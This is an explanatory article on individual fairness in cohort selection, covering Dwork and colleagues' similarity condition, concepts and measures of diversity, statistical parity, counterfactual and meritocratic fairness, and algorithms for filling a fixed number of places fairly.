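# Treating similar applicants similarly: individual fairness in selection and its effect on the diversity of the chosen cohort

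## Choosing a cohort: performance, scores, groups and diversity

Universities, employers and scholarship programmes regularly have more applicants than they can accept. One common idea of fairness is that a selector should treat two applicants similarly if they are similar in what matters for the task. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) turned this idea into a mathematical condition that computer scientists now call individual fairness.

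Many of the same institutions also want the people they choose to be diverse. In some pools the two aims don't conflict, but a selector can treat similar applicants similarly and still choose a group quite unlike the pool it came from. Whether that happens, and whether it is unfair, depends on how well the selector can observe the quality it wants to reward and on how it defines diversity.

### The selection problem

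A cohort is the set of people a selector chooses together. The selector has a fixed number of places, more applicants than it can accept, and some quality it wants to reward, such as how well a person would do in the job or course. This quality, called performance, can't be observed when the selector chooses because it lies in the future, and for rejected applicants it never occurs. The selector instead has a score, which may be a test result, a grade, an interview mark or a statistical model's prediction. The simplest way to use scores is a cutoff rule, under which the selector ranks the applicants by score and accepts the highest-ranked until the places run out.

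Selecting a cohort fairly is harder than many other decisions about people because the number of places is fixed, so giving one applicant a place means that someone else does not get it. In the main example of Dwork and colleagues' paper, by contrast, an advertising network sorts a website's visitors into categories, and a credit card company uses the categories to decide which card to show each visitor. One visitor's offer does not limit what the next can be offered. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (2020) describes the problem with limited places, which Dwork and Christina Ilvento had named the cohort selection problem. The selector must pick exactly *n* people, and each person's probability of selection must still respect individual fairness.

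### Scores that differ between groups

Applicants also belong to groups, such as those based on sex, ethnicity, social class or region. Scores correlate with group membership when knowing an applicant's group changes one's best guess at the applicant's score, and likewise for performance. Either correlation can exist without the other.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 places, 800 from group A and 200 from group B. Scores in each group follow a bell-shaped curve with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of a group's members score within one point of their group's average. The average score is 0 in group A and −0.5 in group B.

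With a gap of this size, the two groups' scores still overlap a great deal. About 31 per cent of group B, some 62 people, score above group A's average. If one applicant is picked at random from each group, the one from B will have the higher score 36 per cent of the time. So group membership is a poor guide to any single person's score, even though the averages differ.

Scores and group labels alone cannot show what causes the gap. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) illustrates this with college admissions in the United States, where many colleges use a standardised test, the SAT. One group may have lower SAT scores because past disadvantage has left its members less well prepared, so the scores reflect a real difference in skills. Or the SAT may assess that group's skills badly, producing the same gap even though the groups are equally skilled. A gap can also arise among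 applicants that does not exist in the wider population, if weaker students from B apply and weaker students from A do not. All of these explanations can be true at once.

Dai, Fazelpour and Lipton (2021), in *Fair Machine Learning Under Partial Compliance*, simulated a job market with almost the same setup: two groups, bell-shaped scores with a standard deviation of 1, and an average 0.3 lower for the disadvantaged group. They took no position on whether the gap came from biased appraisal or from skill differences caused by earlier discrimination. The 0.5 gap between A and B calls for the same caution, because it is a gap in scores and implies a gap in performance only under a further assumption. If the scores are inaccurate for B, two applicants with equal scores may not be equally good.

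### Three concepts of diversity

Professional selectors do not agree on what diversity is. For *Diversity is Having the Diversity*, Natarajan, Viswanathan and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 people who choose the winners of international scholarships and similar awards. The selectors defined diversity vaguely, and one of their answers became the paper's title. They were more definite about why diversity matters. Eight mentioned bringing different perspectives together, and nine mentioned having a cohort that represents a larger population. Another theme was the need to read each application in light of the applicant's circumstances, which has much more to do with judging individuals than with the make-up of the cohort.

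*Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* (Steel, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2018) separates a concept of diversity, which is an understanding of what makes a group diverse, from a measure, which is a formula that puts a number on it. Both assume an attribute, such as gender or religion, that divides people into categories. With *n* categories, a cohort's composition is the list of each category's share of the cohort, *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, and the shares add up to 1. Cohort diversity is a property of this list, and Steel and colleagues distinguish three concepts of it.

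Under the egalitarian concept, a cohort is diverse to the extent that its members are spread equally across the categories. Diversity is lowest when everyone falls into one category and highest when each of the *n* categories has a share of 1/*n*. Under the representative concept, a cohort is diverse to the extent that its shares match those of a chosen reference population. The normic concept starts from a category that people treat as the norm, usually the group that holds power. The fewer members of a cohort belong to that category, the more diverse the cohort is. The norm need not be the majority. For example, men can be the norm in a patriarchal society with slightly more women than men.

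Steel and colleagues illustrate these concepts with the crowd at a Sikh festival, the 2017 Vaisakhi celebrations in Vancouver. The crowd was not diverse on the egalitarian concept, because almost everyone there had the same religion. It was diverse on the normic concept, because Christians are the norm in Canada and few of the people attending were Christians. It was also diverse on the representative concept if the attribute is the branch of Sikhism and the reference population is North American Sikhs, since the main branches were present in about the same proportions as in that population.

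The most common egalitarian measure is Blau's index, named after the sociologist Peter Blau:

Blau's index = 1 − (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*ₙ²)

The index is the probability that two random draws from the cohort, with the first person put back before the second draw, pick people from different categories. It is 0 for a cohort with one category and at most 0.5 for a cohort with two. Three categories of equal size give 0.67, and four give 0.75.

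The A and B example shows how the concepts differ. Suppose A has long held most positions of power and is therefore the norm, and the pool of 1,000 is the reference population. Here are three possible cohorts of 100.

| Cohort | Egalitarian: Blau's index | Representative: places that would have to change hands to match the pool | Normic: share from outside A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 from A, 20 from B | 0.32 | 0 | 20% |
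| 50 from A, 50 from B | 0.50 | 30 | 50% |
| 20 from A, 80 from B | 0.32 | 60 | 80% |

Each cohort ranks highest under one concept. Blau's index is the same for 80 from A and 20 from B as for the reverse, because it depends on the sizes of the shares and not on which group has which share. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga (2021), in *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems*, give this as a reason for having comparative concepts, since swapping the shares of a dominant group and an excluded one can matter a great deal but does not change a symmetric index.

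The three concepts give different rankings only once B has more than 20 of the places. At 20 or fewer, they rank cohorts the same way, because each place B loses makes the shares less equal, takes the cohort further from the pool and raises the share of the norm. A cohort with 10 people from B, for example, is less diverse than the pool under all three concepts.

Even measures of the same concept of diversity can rank cohorts differently when there are three or more categories. For example, one committee of ten might be split 6–2–2 between three categories and another 5–5–0. Blau's index rates the 6–2–2 committee as more diverse, at 0.56 against 0.50. The Berger–Parker index, which depends only on the size of the largest category, rates the 5–5–0 committee as more diverse. With only two categories, all reasonable egalitarian indices rank cohorts in the same order.

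For a selector who wants the most diverse group, the choice of target usually matters more than the choice of diversity index. Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Diversity as Majorization*, consider groups of nine people with low, middle and high incomes. If the target is three of each, a group with 2, 3 and 4 people is more diverse than a group with 1, 4 and 4. If the target instead matches a population split in the proportions 1, 4 and 4, the ranking reverses. They also prove that, once the selector has fixed a target, a broad class of indices agrees on which available groups are the most diverse, even if the indices rank the other groups differently.

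Someone has to choose the target, because the formula does not supply it. Steel and colleagues note that an engineering department's staff might be representative by gender of recent engineering PhDs but quite unrepresentative of the university's undergraduates. *Diversity and Inclusion Metrics in Subset Selection* (Mitchell, Baker and colleagues, 2020) makes the choice explicitly political. It uses "heterogeneity" for variety of any kind and "diversity" only for variety in attributes tied to differences in power, such as gender and race, with targets that the designer must set. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga count the paper among the rare attempts to measure the normic concept.

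### Statistical parity

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who get a place. Statistical parity, which many authors call demographic parity, means that selection rates are equal across groups. For a yes-or-no decision, Dwork and colleagues say that two groups have parity up to bias ε when their selection rates differ by at most ε. Under exact parity, learning that an applicant got a place does not change the probability that they belong to a particular group. If 20 per cent of applicants belong to group B, so do 20 per cent of the cohort.

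If *b* of the 100 places go to B, B's selection rate is *b*/200 and A's is (100 − *b*)/800. The rates are equal, at 10 per cent, only when *b* is 20. B then has 20 per cent of the places, which is also its share of the pool. In general, selection rates are equal exactly when each group's share of the cohort equals its share of the pool, so the same formula can measure both statistical parity and representative diversity.

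Equal selection rates are easy to confuse with equal shares of the cohort. If 800 people apply from group A and 200 from group B, a cohort with 50 from each has equal shares, but the selection rates are 6.25 per cent for A and 25 per cent for B. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025) lists equal numbers as a separate requirement, called "equal selection". Mitchell and colleagues liken a target of equal representation to demographic parity, but the two are the same only if the groups apply in equal numbers.

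Fazelpour and De-Arteaga argue that representative diversity and parity are different things, even though they share a formula. If there is a good reason for using a particular reference population, a cohort that matches it is diverse in the representative sense, and no further evidence is needed. Selection rates do not show whether anyone has discriminated, because that depends on how the selector reached its choices. But under the 80 per cent rule used in the United States, a selection rate for one group below four-fifths of another's creates a presumption of disparate impact, meaning that a practice has harmed one group disproportionately. In the example, that happens when B gets 16 places or fewer.

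A representative cohort also does not show that individual applicants were treated fairly. Dwork and colleagues describe a selector who deliberately picks unqualified members of a disfavoured group in order to claim later that investing in such people is pointless. Selection rates can be equal across groups, and the cohort therefore representative, even though the strong applicants whom the selector passed over have good reason to complain.

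Parity compares the cohort with the people who applied, while an institution that cares about representation may want to compare it with a whole country. Dai and colleagues simulated employers that use each comparison. If group B makes up 25 per cent of the population but only 15 per cent of an employer's applicants, an employer aiming for local parity draws 15 per cent of its hires from B, and one aiming for global parity draws 25 per cent. Local parity is fair to applicants in the sense that it selects each group at the same rate, but a group that is underrepresented among applicants will be equally underrepresented in the cohort.

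### Reasons for valuing diversity

The political reasons for valuing diversity depend on the concept of diversity. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga connect egalitarian diversity with the ideal of equal participation, representative diversity with representative democracy, and normic diversity with social justice and opposition to domination.

Diversity can also have epistemic benefits, meaning that it helps a group learn and solve problems. The argument for egalitarian diversity is that people with different backgrounds may bring different information and methods, and so cover more of the possible solutions. Steel and colleagues discuss a well-known model by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which, under certain conditions, a random group of problem-solvers from a varied pool does better than a team of the best individuals. Representative diversity suits a panel of experts on a question where the evidence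 is strong, because equal seats for every opinion would give fringe views too much weight. The argument for normic diversity comes from standpoint theory, a school of feminist philosophy, which holds that members of marginalised groups are often better placed to understand how unjust institutions work. This argument plausibly applies to a panel on sexual harassment in a male-dominated profession.

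Some people doubt that diversity deserves this attention. Natarajan and colleagues cite critics on the left who think it lets organisations document injustice without doing much about it, and critics on the right who think it conflicts with the obligations of a good society.

The evidence links team diversity to performance only very weakly, less than popular business writing suggests. *The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024) pooled 2,638 results from 615 reports. The average correlation was 0.024, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For demographic diversity, such as gender, age and ethnicity, it was 0.014. Both averages are distinguishable from zero but far below 0.1, the smallest correlation the researchers had decided in advance to count as substantial.

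Wallrich and colleagues estimate that true correlations vary widely around the average, with four-fifths lying between about −0.17 and 0.22. Results were more favourable where tasks were complex or called for creativity. *Composition considerations for fluid teams* collects earlier pooled estimates for gender diversity, which range from −0.06 to −0.01. *Diversity and performance in healthcare* (2026) finds both benefits and unintended harms, with harms particularly where diversity is very high or where several differences coincide and split a team into camps.

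These numbers support only cautious conclusions in either direction. They are mostly correlations, so they do not show what would happen if an institution changed whom it selected. Nearly half of the studies in Wallrich and colleagues' sample concern management teams, and only 9 per cent of the results on demographic diversity are about race or ethnicity. Much of this research also relies on egalitarian measures, which cannot separate the effects of sameness from the effects of dominance. For example, Steel and colleagues cite a review which found that added gender diversity caused more discord in mostly male groups than in balanced ones. The review had too little data on mostly female groups to tell whether this was due to having one large majority or to having a majority of men.

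Besides, a cohort is often not a team, and a hundred new students may never work on a common task. So the case for diversity in most admissions decisions probably has to rest on the political reasons, with the epistemic ones kept for settings where the people chosen will work through problems together.

### Sets and pairs

Diversity is a property of the whole cohort, but individual fairness is defined for pairs of applicants. Dwork and colleagues propose that the gap between any two applicants' chances of selection be no larger than the difference between the applicants themselves. A pool of 1,000 applicants contains 499,500 pairs, and the make-up of the cohort plays no part in comparing any of them.

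Conversely, no single applicant determines how diverse a cohort is. Steel and colleagues point out that calling one person diverse would be absurd under the egalitarian concept of diversity. Phrases like "diverse candidate" make sense only under the normic concept, where they mean that the person differs from the norm. Giving the last place to an applicant from B makes the cohort more representative if 12 of the other 99 members come from B, but not if 25 do, even though the applicant and their score are the same.

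A lottery can satisfy individual fairness without guaranteeing a diverse cohort. If every applicant has a one-in-ten chance, every pair is treated identically, and the expected selection rate is 10 per cent in both groups. But the number of people selected from B averages 20, with a standard deviation of nearly 4, and in more than one draw in ten it is 15 or lower.

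## Similar treatment as a formal condition

Plato and Aristotle both held that justice means treating like cases alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this formal proportionalism and describes it as the dominant view of equality before Rousseau. The principle leaves open how a selector should treat applicants who are not equal. Two applicants are rarely exactly alike, so it offers little guidance until someone decides how alike they are and how far their treatment may differ as a result. Dwork and colleagues express both the similarity and the permitted difference in treatment as numbers.

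### The Lipschitz condition

Their definition applies to a randomised rule, *M*, which assigns each applicant *x* a probability for every possible outcome. *Mx* is the list of these probabilities. If *Mx* is 0.9 for admission and 0.1 for rejection, the selector decides *x*'s application by a random draw with those odds.

The similarity metric *d* gives a number *d*(*x*, *y*) for how different applicants *x* and *y* are with respect to the task. This distance is never negative, is the same in both directions, and is 0 between an applicant and themselves. It can also be 0 between two different applicants if they differ only in ways that don't matter for the task. A metric in the strict mathematical sense also obeys the triangle inequality, which means that *d*(*x*, *z*) is never greater than *d*(*x*, *y*) + *d*(*y*, *z*). The definition of individual fairness works without this property, though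 some of the proofs rely on it.

Another distance, *D*, measures how differently the rule treats two applicants, by comparing *Mx* with *My*. The rule is individually fair if, for every pair of applicants,

*D*(*Mx*, *My*) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*)

Mathematicians call an inequality of this kind a Lipschitz condition. It limits how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. Here the input is an applicant and the output is that applicant's chance of being selected, so two similar applicants can't have very different chances.

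Dwork and colleagues' first candidate for *D* is total variation distance. If *P* and *Q* are two lists of probabilities, it is

*D*(*P*, *Q*) = ½ × the sum over all outcomes *a* of |*P*(*a*) − *Q*(*a*)|

This distance is 0 when the lists are identical and 1 when they have no possible outcome in common. If the only outcomes are getting a place and not getting one, the distance is the gap between the two applicants' chances of a place.

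In *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, Fleisher (2021) describes two college applicants, *x* and *y*, who come from the same school and have similar grades and test scores, but *y*'s family is less wealthy. The metric leaves out wealth, based on the moral judgement that it should not affect admission, and places the applicants 0.01 apart. An algorithm gives *x* a 0.9 chance of admission and *y* a 0.7 chance, perhaps because its designers trained it on past admissions. The gap of 0.2 is twenty times what the condition allows. If *x*'s chance stays at 0.9, *y*'s must be at least 0.89.

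With more than two outcomes, total variation distance also captures differences that don't appear in the overall admission rate. Suppose *x* has a 50 per cent chance of a place with a scholarship and a 30 per cent chance of a place without one, and *y* has the reverse. Both have an 80 per cent chance of getting in, but the distance between their outcome distributions is 0.2.

Total variation is a rather blunt measure when places are scarce. If the typical applicant has a 10 per cent chance, two applicants at distance 0.1 can have chances of 10 per cent and zero without breaking the condition. Dwork and colleagues offer an alternative in which *D* is the largest logarithm of the ratio between two applicants' probabilities for any outcome. At a distance of 0.1, if one applicant has a 10 per cent chance, the other must then have at least 9 per cent. Other kinds of outcome need other measures.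 *Individual Fairness in Algorithmic Hiring* (Davidopoulos, Symeonidis and Sacharidis, 2025) studies job recommendations, where the outcome is a ranked list, and compares two people's lists by Kendall's τ distance, which depends on how many pairs of jobs the lists put in opposite orders. Most of the work on cohorts uses total variation.

### Choosing a rule under the condition

Many rules satisfy the condition for any given metric, and Dwork and colleagues let the selector's own aims decide between them. The selector states a loss *L*(*x*, *a*) for every applicant *x* and outcome *a*, which is how bad it would be for the selector if *x* received *a*. The task is then to find the fair rule with the lowest expected loss:

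minimise the average over applicants *x* of the sum over outcomes *a* of *Mx*(*a*) × *L*(*x*, *a*)

subject to *D*(*Mx*, *My*) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*) for every pair *x*, *y*

Each applicant's probabilities must also be non-negative and add up to 1. The problem is a linear program because the loss and the constraints are linear in the unknown probabilities *Mx*(*a*), once each absolute value is rewritten as two inequalities. Computers can solve such programs efficiently, although a pool of 1,000 applicants with yes-or-no decisions produces almost a million inequalities.

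Suppose two applicants, *x* and *y*, are at distance 0.01, and the selector gains 3 units by admitting *x* and loses 1 unit by admitting *y*. Without the condition, the selector would admit *x* and reject *y*. Under the condition, the best rule admits *x* for certain and *y* with probability 0.99, because the gain from *x* outweighs the loss from *y*. If admitting *y* loses 5 units instead, the best rule rejects *y* for certain and admits *x* with probability only 0.01. Similar applicants therefore get similar chances of admission, and the selector's gains and losses determine whether those chances are high or low.

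The condition is a hard constraint, so no gain to the selector, however large, can justify breaking it. But selectors can use the same metric for different purposes. Dwork and colleagues point out that one lender might use a metric of creditworthiness to find customers with good credit, while another uses it to find customers with poor credit.

"Fairness Through Awareness" proposes that someone other than the selector supply the similarity metric. Ideally the metric expresses the truth about who is similar to whom for the task, and failing that, society's best current approximation. A regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it, and it would be public and open to revision. The paper also notes that institutions already use metrics without calling them that, such as credit scores for loans or combinations of grades and test scores for college admission.

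*Fairness Through Awareness* (2012) calls the availability of a metric one of the most challenging parts of its framework, and *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026) describes the need to specify a meaningful comparison as a recurring challenge. Once engineers have a metric, they can enforce the condition by altering the data before training a model, adding a penalty for unfairness during training, or adjusting the finished model's predictions. Auditing a model also requires a tolerance, which sets how close two people must be to count as similar. *Is Fairness Truly Fair?* (2026) finds that most researchers have worked on the distance and left the tolerance vague. Two auditors could therefore examine the same model with the same distance and disagree about whether it is fair.

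### Why statistical parity is not enough

Dwork and colleagues developed their condition partly because they thought equal selection rates (statistical parity) were a poor guarantee of fairness to individuals. They give three examples in which parity holds but the treatment of individuals is "blatantly unfair".

In the culture of a minority group, the most talented students might go into science and engineering and the less talented into finance, while the reverse is true in the rest of the population. If an organisation doesn't know this and looks for the most talented people by selecting for economics, it can take the same share of both groups and still end up with the less talented members of the minority, because it ignores group membership.

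In another case, called a self-fulfilling prophecy, the selector deliberately picks unqualified members of a disfavoured group. A milder version apparently occurs in hiring. Auditors check that a firm interviews enough minority candidates, but the firm takes less care to invite the strongest ones, who might compete for the job.

The remaining example is subset targeting. An advertiser shows an advert at equal rates to members and non-members of a group, but picks members likely to want the product and non-members very unlikely to want it. Parity for the whole group does not imply parity for the subsets that matter, so a firm could also hire men and women at equal rates and never hire a mother.

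In the pool of 800 applicants from group A and 200 from group B, equal selection rates can still violate individual fairness. If a selector picks the best 80 people from A and draws 20 names from B at random, both selection rates are 10 per cent. But the strongest applicants from A are certain of a place, while equally strong applicants from B have a one-in-ten chance. If these applicants are close under the metric, the gap of 0.9 in their selection probabilities breaks the condition. Fleisher cites the ability to catch this kind of cherry-picking as one of the main arguments for individual fairness.

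But individual fairness gives this protection only if the metric is right. In the talent example, a metric that treated an interest in economics as a sign of ability in both groups would permit the same mistake. The three examples show only that parity is insufficient, and Dwork and colleagues accept that parity is sometimes desirable. Whether their condition produces parity depends on the earthmover distance between the groups under the metric.

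### What the condition leaves open

The condition limits how differently a selector may treat two applicants, but it never requires the selector to treat them differently, however dissimilar they are. A lottery that gives everyone the same chance therefore always satisfies it, and so does rejecting everybody. Fleisher uses the example of a system that recommends rejecting every application to a college to argue that similar treatment can't be the definition of fairness. Applicants who could have done well have a legitimate complaint even though everyone received the same treatment. A selector that must fill a limited number of places can't reject everyone, but the strongest applicants could make much the same complaint about a lottery.

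The condition also doesn't require the stronger applicant to have the better chance, because *d*(*x*, *y*) measures how different two applicants are, not which is better. If a strong and a weak applicant are at distance 0.3, a rule that gives the weak one a 50 per cent chance of selection and the strong one 20 per cent satisfies the condition. The selector's loss function will usually prevent this.

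The condition excludes cutoff rules, one of the most common ways of selecting people. An applicant just above the cutoff has a selection probability of 1 and an applicant just below it has a probability of 0, so the rule breaks the condition unless the two are at distance 1. Fleisher reports a similar point by B. Johnson and Jordan, who found that a formal version of the like-cases maxim rules out sharp legal thresholds such as a minimum driving age. Any rule without randomness breaks the condition if it accepts one of two similar people and rejects the other. In most pools, then, a selector needs some kind of lottery to satisfy the condition exactly.

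A fair rule can still give applicants with higher scores a better chance. In the pool of 1,000, a cutoff for 100 places falls at a score of about 1.2. Suppose the metric sets the distance between two applicants at half the gap between their scores, up to a maximum of 1. Applicants with scores of 1.21 and 1.20 are then at distance 0.005. A fair alternative to the cutoff gives applicants below about 0.4 no chance and those above about 2.4 a certain place, with the chance rising in between by half a percentage point for every 0.01 of score. Under this rule, the applicants at 1.21 and 1.20 both have a chance of about 40 per cent. The average score in the cohort falls from about 1.7 under the cutoff to about 1.5.

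### Ignoring group membership

A similarity metric may take account of an applicant's group if that helps to judge who is really similar to whom, which is why the title of Dwork and colleagues' paper refers to "awareness". People often take similar treatment to mean instead that a selector should ignore group membership. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call this fairness through unawareness, and Dwork and colleagues call it fairness through blindness.

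Blindness can fail because other data can reveal the missing attribute. Dwork and colleagues cite a study that used the sexual preferences of a man's male Facebook friends to predict whether he was interested in men. Deleting the relevant fields from his own profile would not have hidden this. Redlining, the practice of denying financial services to certain neighbourhoods, works the same way when neighbourhood is a proxy for race.

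Blindness can also create unfairness where none existed, as Kusner and colleagues show with an example from car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of a certain race also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive or accident-prone than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by the colour of the car, without looking at race, will overcharge them. In a simple linear model, the insurer can correct this by including race, because it can then separate the effect of race on the preference for red from the effect of aggression.

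### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues propose their own condition, counterfactual fairness, which a decision about a person meets if its probability would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Checking this requires a causal model, which is a set of equations for how each attribute depends on others and on unobserved background factors. The analyst first infers the person's background factors, such as aggressiveness, from what is known about the person, then changes the person's group in the model and recalculates everything that group membership affects, including the decision.

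Individual fairness compares two real applicants, whereas counterfactual fairness compares one applicant with a hypothetical version of the same person. A rule can therefore satisfy either condition without satisfying the other. For example, a cutoff on a background factor that group membership does not affect is counterfactually fair, but it treats nearly identical applicants differently if they fall on opposite sides of the cutoff.

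The reverse can happen with loans. Kusner and colleagues describe a world in which prejudiced employers refuse to hire members of one group, who then default on loans more often because they have no work. Even a perfect forecast of default is not counterfactually fair here, since the person's group helps cause the default. A metric based on ability to repay would put employed and unemployed borrowers far apart, so individual fairness would let a lender treat them differently.

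Each approach needs an input that is hard to get. Individual fairness leaves the choice of similarity metric open. Kusner and colleagues see this as a strength because it makes the idea general, but also as a weakness because there is no unified way to define similarity. Their condition uses a causal model instead of a metric, and they admit that the model rests on strong assumptions.

### Meritocratic fairness

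A selector might also want a guarantee that better applicants are never worse off. *Fairness in Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) defines fairness this way, and later authors call it meritocratic fairness. In the paper's model, the selector sees one applicant from each of several groups in every round and chooses one. An applicant's quality is the expected payoff from choosing them, and the selector has to learn from experience how applications relate to quality in each group. For example, a test score may mean less in a wealthy population that hires tutors. A selection method is fair if, with high probability, it never gives one applicant a greater chance than another unless the first applicant's expected payoff is higher.

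A cutoff on true quality meets the meritocratic condition, since everyone above the line is better than everyone below it, but it fails Dwork and colleagues' condition for applicants just either side of the line. A lottery that slightly favours weaker applicants may meet Dwork and colleagues' condition but fails the meritocratic one. A lottery that gives everyone the same chance meets both. Joseph and colleagues note that meritocratic fairness would be a special case of individual fairness if it required only that applicants with equal expected payoffs have equal chances.

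Joseph and colleagues prove that their fairness condition slows the selector's learning, even though a rule that always picks the best applicant satisfies it. Until the evidence shows that one group's applicant is better, the selector has to keep choosing at random between applicants whose estimated qualities overlap. In the simplest version of the problem, the number of rounds before a fair method performs reasonably well grows with the cube of the number of groups. Doubling the number of groups multiplies the number of rounds by eight, whereas it would only double without the fairness condition. For some kinds of payoff function, the number of rounds grows exponentially.

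*Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (2016) extends the approach to a setting closer to cohort selection, where a company can hire several applicants in each round from a large pool with any number from each group.

Fleisher objects that oppression has shaped who has merit in actual societies, so a method that rewards merit is likely to reproduce the biases that fair algorithms are supposed to reduce. Joseph and colleagues accept part of the premise, stating that their definition does not require equal rates across groups and that a group that is less creditworthy on average may receive fewer loans.

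### When the number of places is fixed

Suppose a selector gives every applicant a fair chance of acceptance and decides each case separately. With 1,000 applicants and a 10 per cent chance each, the number of acceptances averages 100 but often differs from that by ten or more. If there are exactly 100 places, the selector has to correct the difference, and the obvious ways of doing so are unfair.

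Suppose two identical applicants compete for one place, and the rule accepts each with probability 0.8 when the selector considers them. The selector takes them in order and must fill the place, so the first gets it with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. Their chances differ by 0.6, although the distance between them is 0. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, point out that the order often favours some applicants, because people with friends or relatives at a company tend to hear about vacancies first.

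PermuteThenClassify is the simpler of two proposed ways to turn a fair rule for individuals into a fair rule for cohorts of exactly *n* people. The selector shuffles the list of applicants and applies the original rule to each person in turn, accepting those for whom the rule's random draw comes up "yes". The selector stops when all *n* places are full. If the number of people left equals the number of places left, the selector accepts everyone who remains.

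The proof that this is fair relies on the shuffle. Every order is as likely as the same order with *x* and *y* swapped. Dwork and Ilvento compare *x*'s chance in one order with *y*'s chance in the other and show that the gap is never larger than it was under the original rule, so the average gap over all orders can't be larger either.

PermuteThenClassify works badly if the original rule accepts far too few people. Suppose 1,000 applicants compete for 100 places and the rule gives them an average chance of 1 per cent. The selector will accept about 9 of the first 909 people on the list, then have to take the last 91 whatever their quality. Dwork and Ilvento designed WeightedSampling to avoid this. The selector lists every possible cohort of *n* people, weights each cohort by the sum of its members' chances under the original rule, and draws one with probability proportional to its weight.

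WeightedSampling is fair only if the applicants' original chances add up to at least 1. Otherwise, one applicant could have a tiny chance and everyone else none. WeightedSampling would then always select that applicant, because every cohort with positive weight includes them, but it would not always select near-identical applicants whose original chance was zero. Computation is the larger obstacle, because the number of ways to choose 100 people from 1,000 has 140 digits. Dwork and Ilvento suggest giving irrelevant applicants a weight of zero, which reduces the number of cohorts to consider.

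Both methods need the whole pool, or at least its size, in advance. Dwork and Ilvento prove that no fair method exists when an adversary controls the order in which applicants arrive, the selector must decide on each one immediately, and the number of applicants is unknown. A selector who has to fill *n* places must accept the first *n* arrivals in case nobody else comes, and must then reject the next person, however similar that person is to those already accepted.

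### Cohorts that are both fair and useful

A flat lottery already solves the cohort selection problem, so the selector looks for the best cohort that fairness permits. *Fair and Useful Cohort Selection* (Bairaktari, Langton and colleagues, 2022) shows how to find it. The method starts from scores between 0 and 1 that are themselves fair chances of selection under some metric, which the selector does not need to know. To ensure fairness under any such metric, two candidates' final chances of selection may differ by no more than their scores do. Within this limit, the selector maximizes the expected total score of the cohort.

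The solution is to add the same amount to every candidate's score, or subtract it, so that the resulting chances of selection add up to the number of places. Any chance that would go above 1 or below 0 stays at that limit. In one of the paper's examples, four candidates with scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 compete for two places. The scores add up to 1.9, so each candidate gains 0.025, which leaves the gaps between them unchanged. The final chances are 0.125, 0.325, 0.625 and 0.925.

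The selector must then draw exactly two people with these chances, using a procedure called dependent rounding. It pools the chances of two candidates at a time. For example, the candidates with chances of 0.125 and 0.325 have 0.45 between them, so a weighted draw gives one of them the whole 0.45 and eliminates the other. If two candidates' chances add up to more than 1, one gets a place and the other keeps the remainder. The weights keep everyone's expected chance unchanged, and at the end exactly two people have a place.

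Bairaktari and colleagues compare this with the earlier methods in a case with two places and three candidates, who score 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The best fair rule always selects the strongest candidate and tosses a coin between the other two for the second place, which gives an expected total score of 1.5. The table gives the chances of selection under each method.

| Method | Chance of each candidate with score 0.5 | Chance of the candidate with score 1 | Expected total score |
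|---|---|---|---|
| Shift and round | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| PermuteThenClassify | 0.54 | 0.92 | 1.46 |
| WeightedSampling | 0.63 | 0.75 | 1.38 |

WeightedSampling comes last here, although Dwork and Ilvento expected it to be more useful than PermuteThenClassify in general. They argued that PermuteThenClassify fills places from the end of the list regardless of the quality of the people there. That does no harm in this example, because the original rule can reject only the two weaker candidates. The strongest candidate misses out only when they come last and the rule has already accepted both of the others, which happens one time in twelve.

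Under the best fair rule, a better pool of candidates can produce a slightly worse result for the selector. If the weakest of the four candidates improves from 0.1 to 0.3, the scores add up to 2.1 and the rule now subtracts 0.025 from each score to set the chances of selection. The other three candidates' chances fall by 5 percentage points each, and the expected total score drops from 1.3175 to 1.2975. This happens because the fairness condition now ties the improved candidate's chance to that of the candidate with the same score.

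Bairaktari and colleagues also consider candidates who arrive one by one but can be kept waiting for a decision. If the selector tolerates a small extra gap ε in chances, it needs to hold no more than about 2*k* + 1/ε candidates at a time to fill *k* places. For 100 places and an extra gap of one percentage point, that is about 300 candidates.

*Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) uses the same result with an adjustable limit, so that chances may differ by at most α times the difference in scores. The sloping rule for the pool of 1,000 is the case where α is one-half, so no other rule within that limit achieves a higher expected total score. The paper also distinguishes individual fairness from stability, which requires that small changes in the scores don't change anyone's chances much. A rule that always picks the first *k* names on a list is perfectly stable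 because it ignores the scores, but it can give identical candidates chances of 1 and 0.

### Several selections in a row

Students usually apply to several colleges, and many care most about getting into at least one. Dwork and Ilvento show that this overall chance can be unfair even if every college is fair and all students apply to the same ones. Suppose two students at distance 0.1 have chances of 0.3 and 0.2 at every college, and the colleges decide independently. With five applications each, their chances of at least one offer are 83 and 67 per cent, a gap of 16 percentage points. With twenty applications, both are almost certain of an offer and the gap is only about one point. The problem disappears if every college gives every applicant at least a 50 per cent chance, but competitive admissions don't meet this condition.

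More serious problems can arise when one selection follows another. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* considers a company that hires a team and later promotes its best performer. The hiring is individually fair, and the promotion decision treats similar members of the same team similarly. But a person's chance of promotion depends on who else is on the team. If the company usually pairs minority candidates with a better-qualified colleague from the majority, the minority candidates will seldom be promoted. The company might do this out of malice, or to give each of them a mentor.

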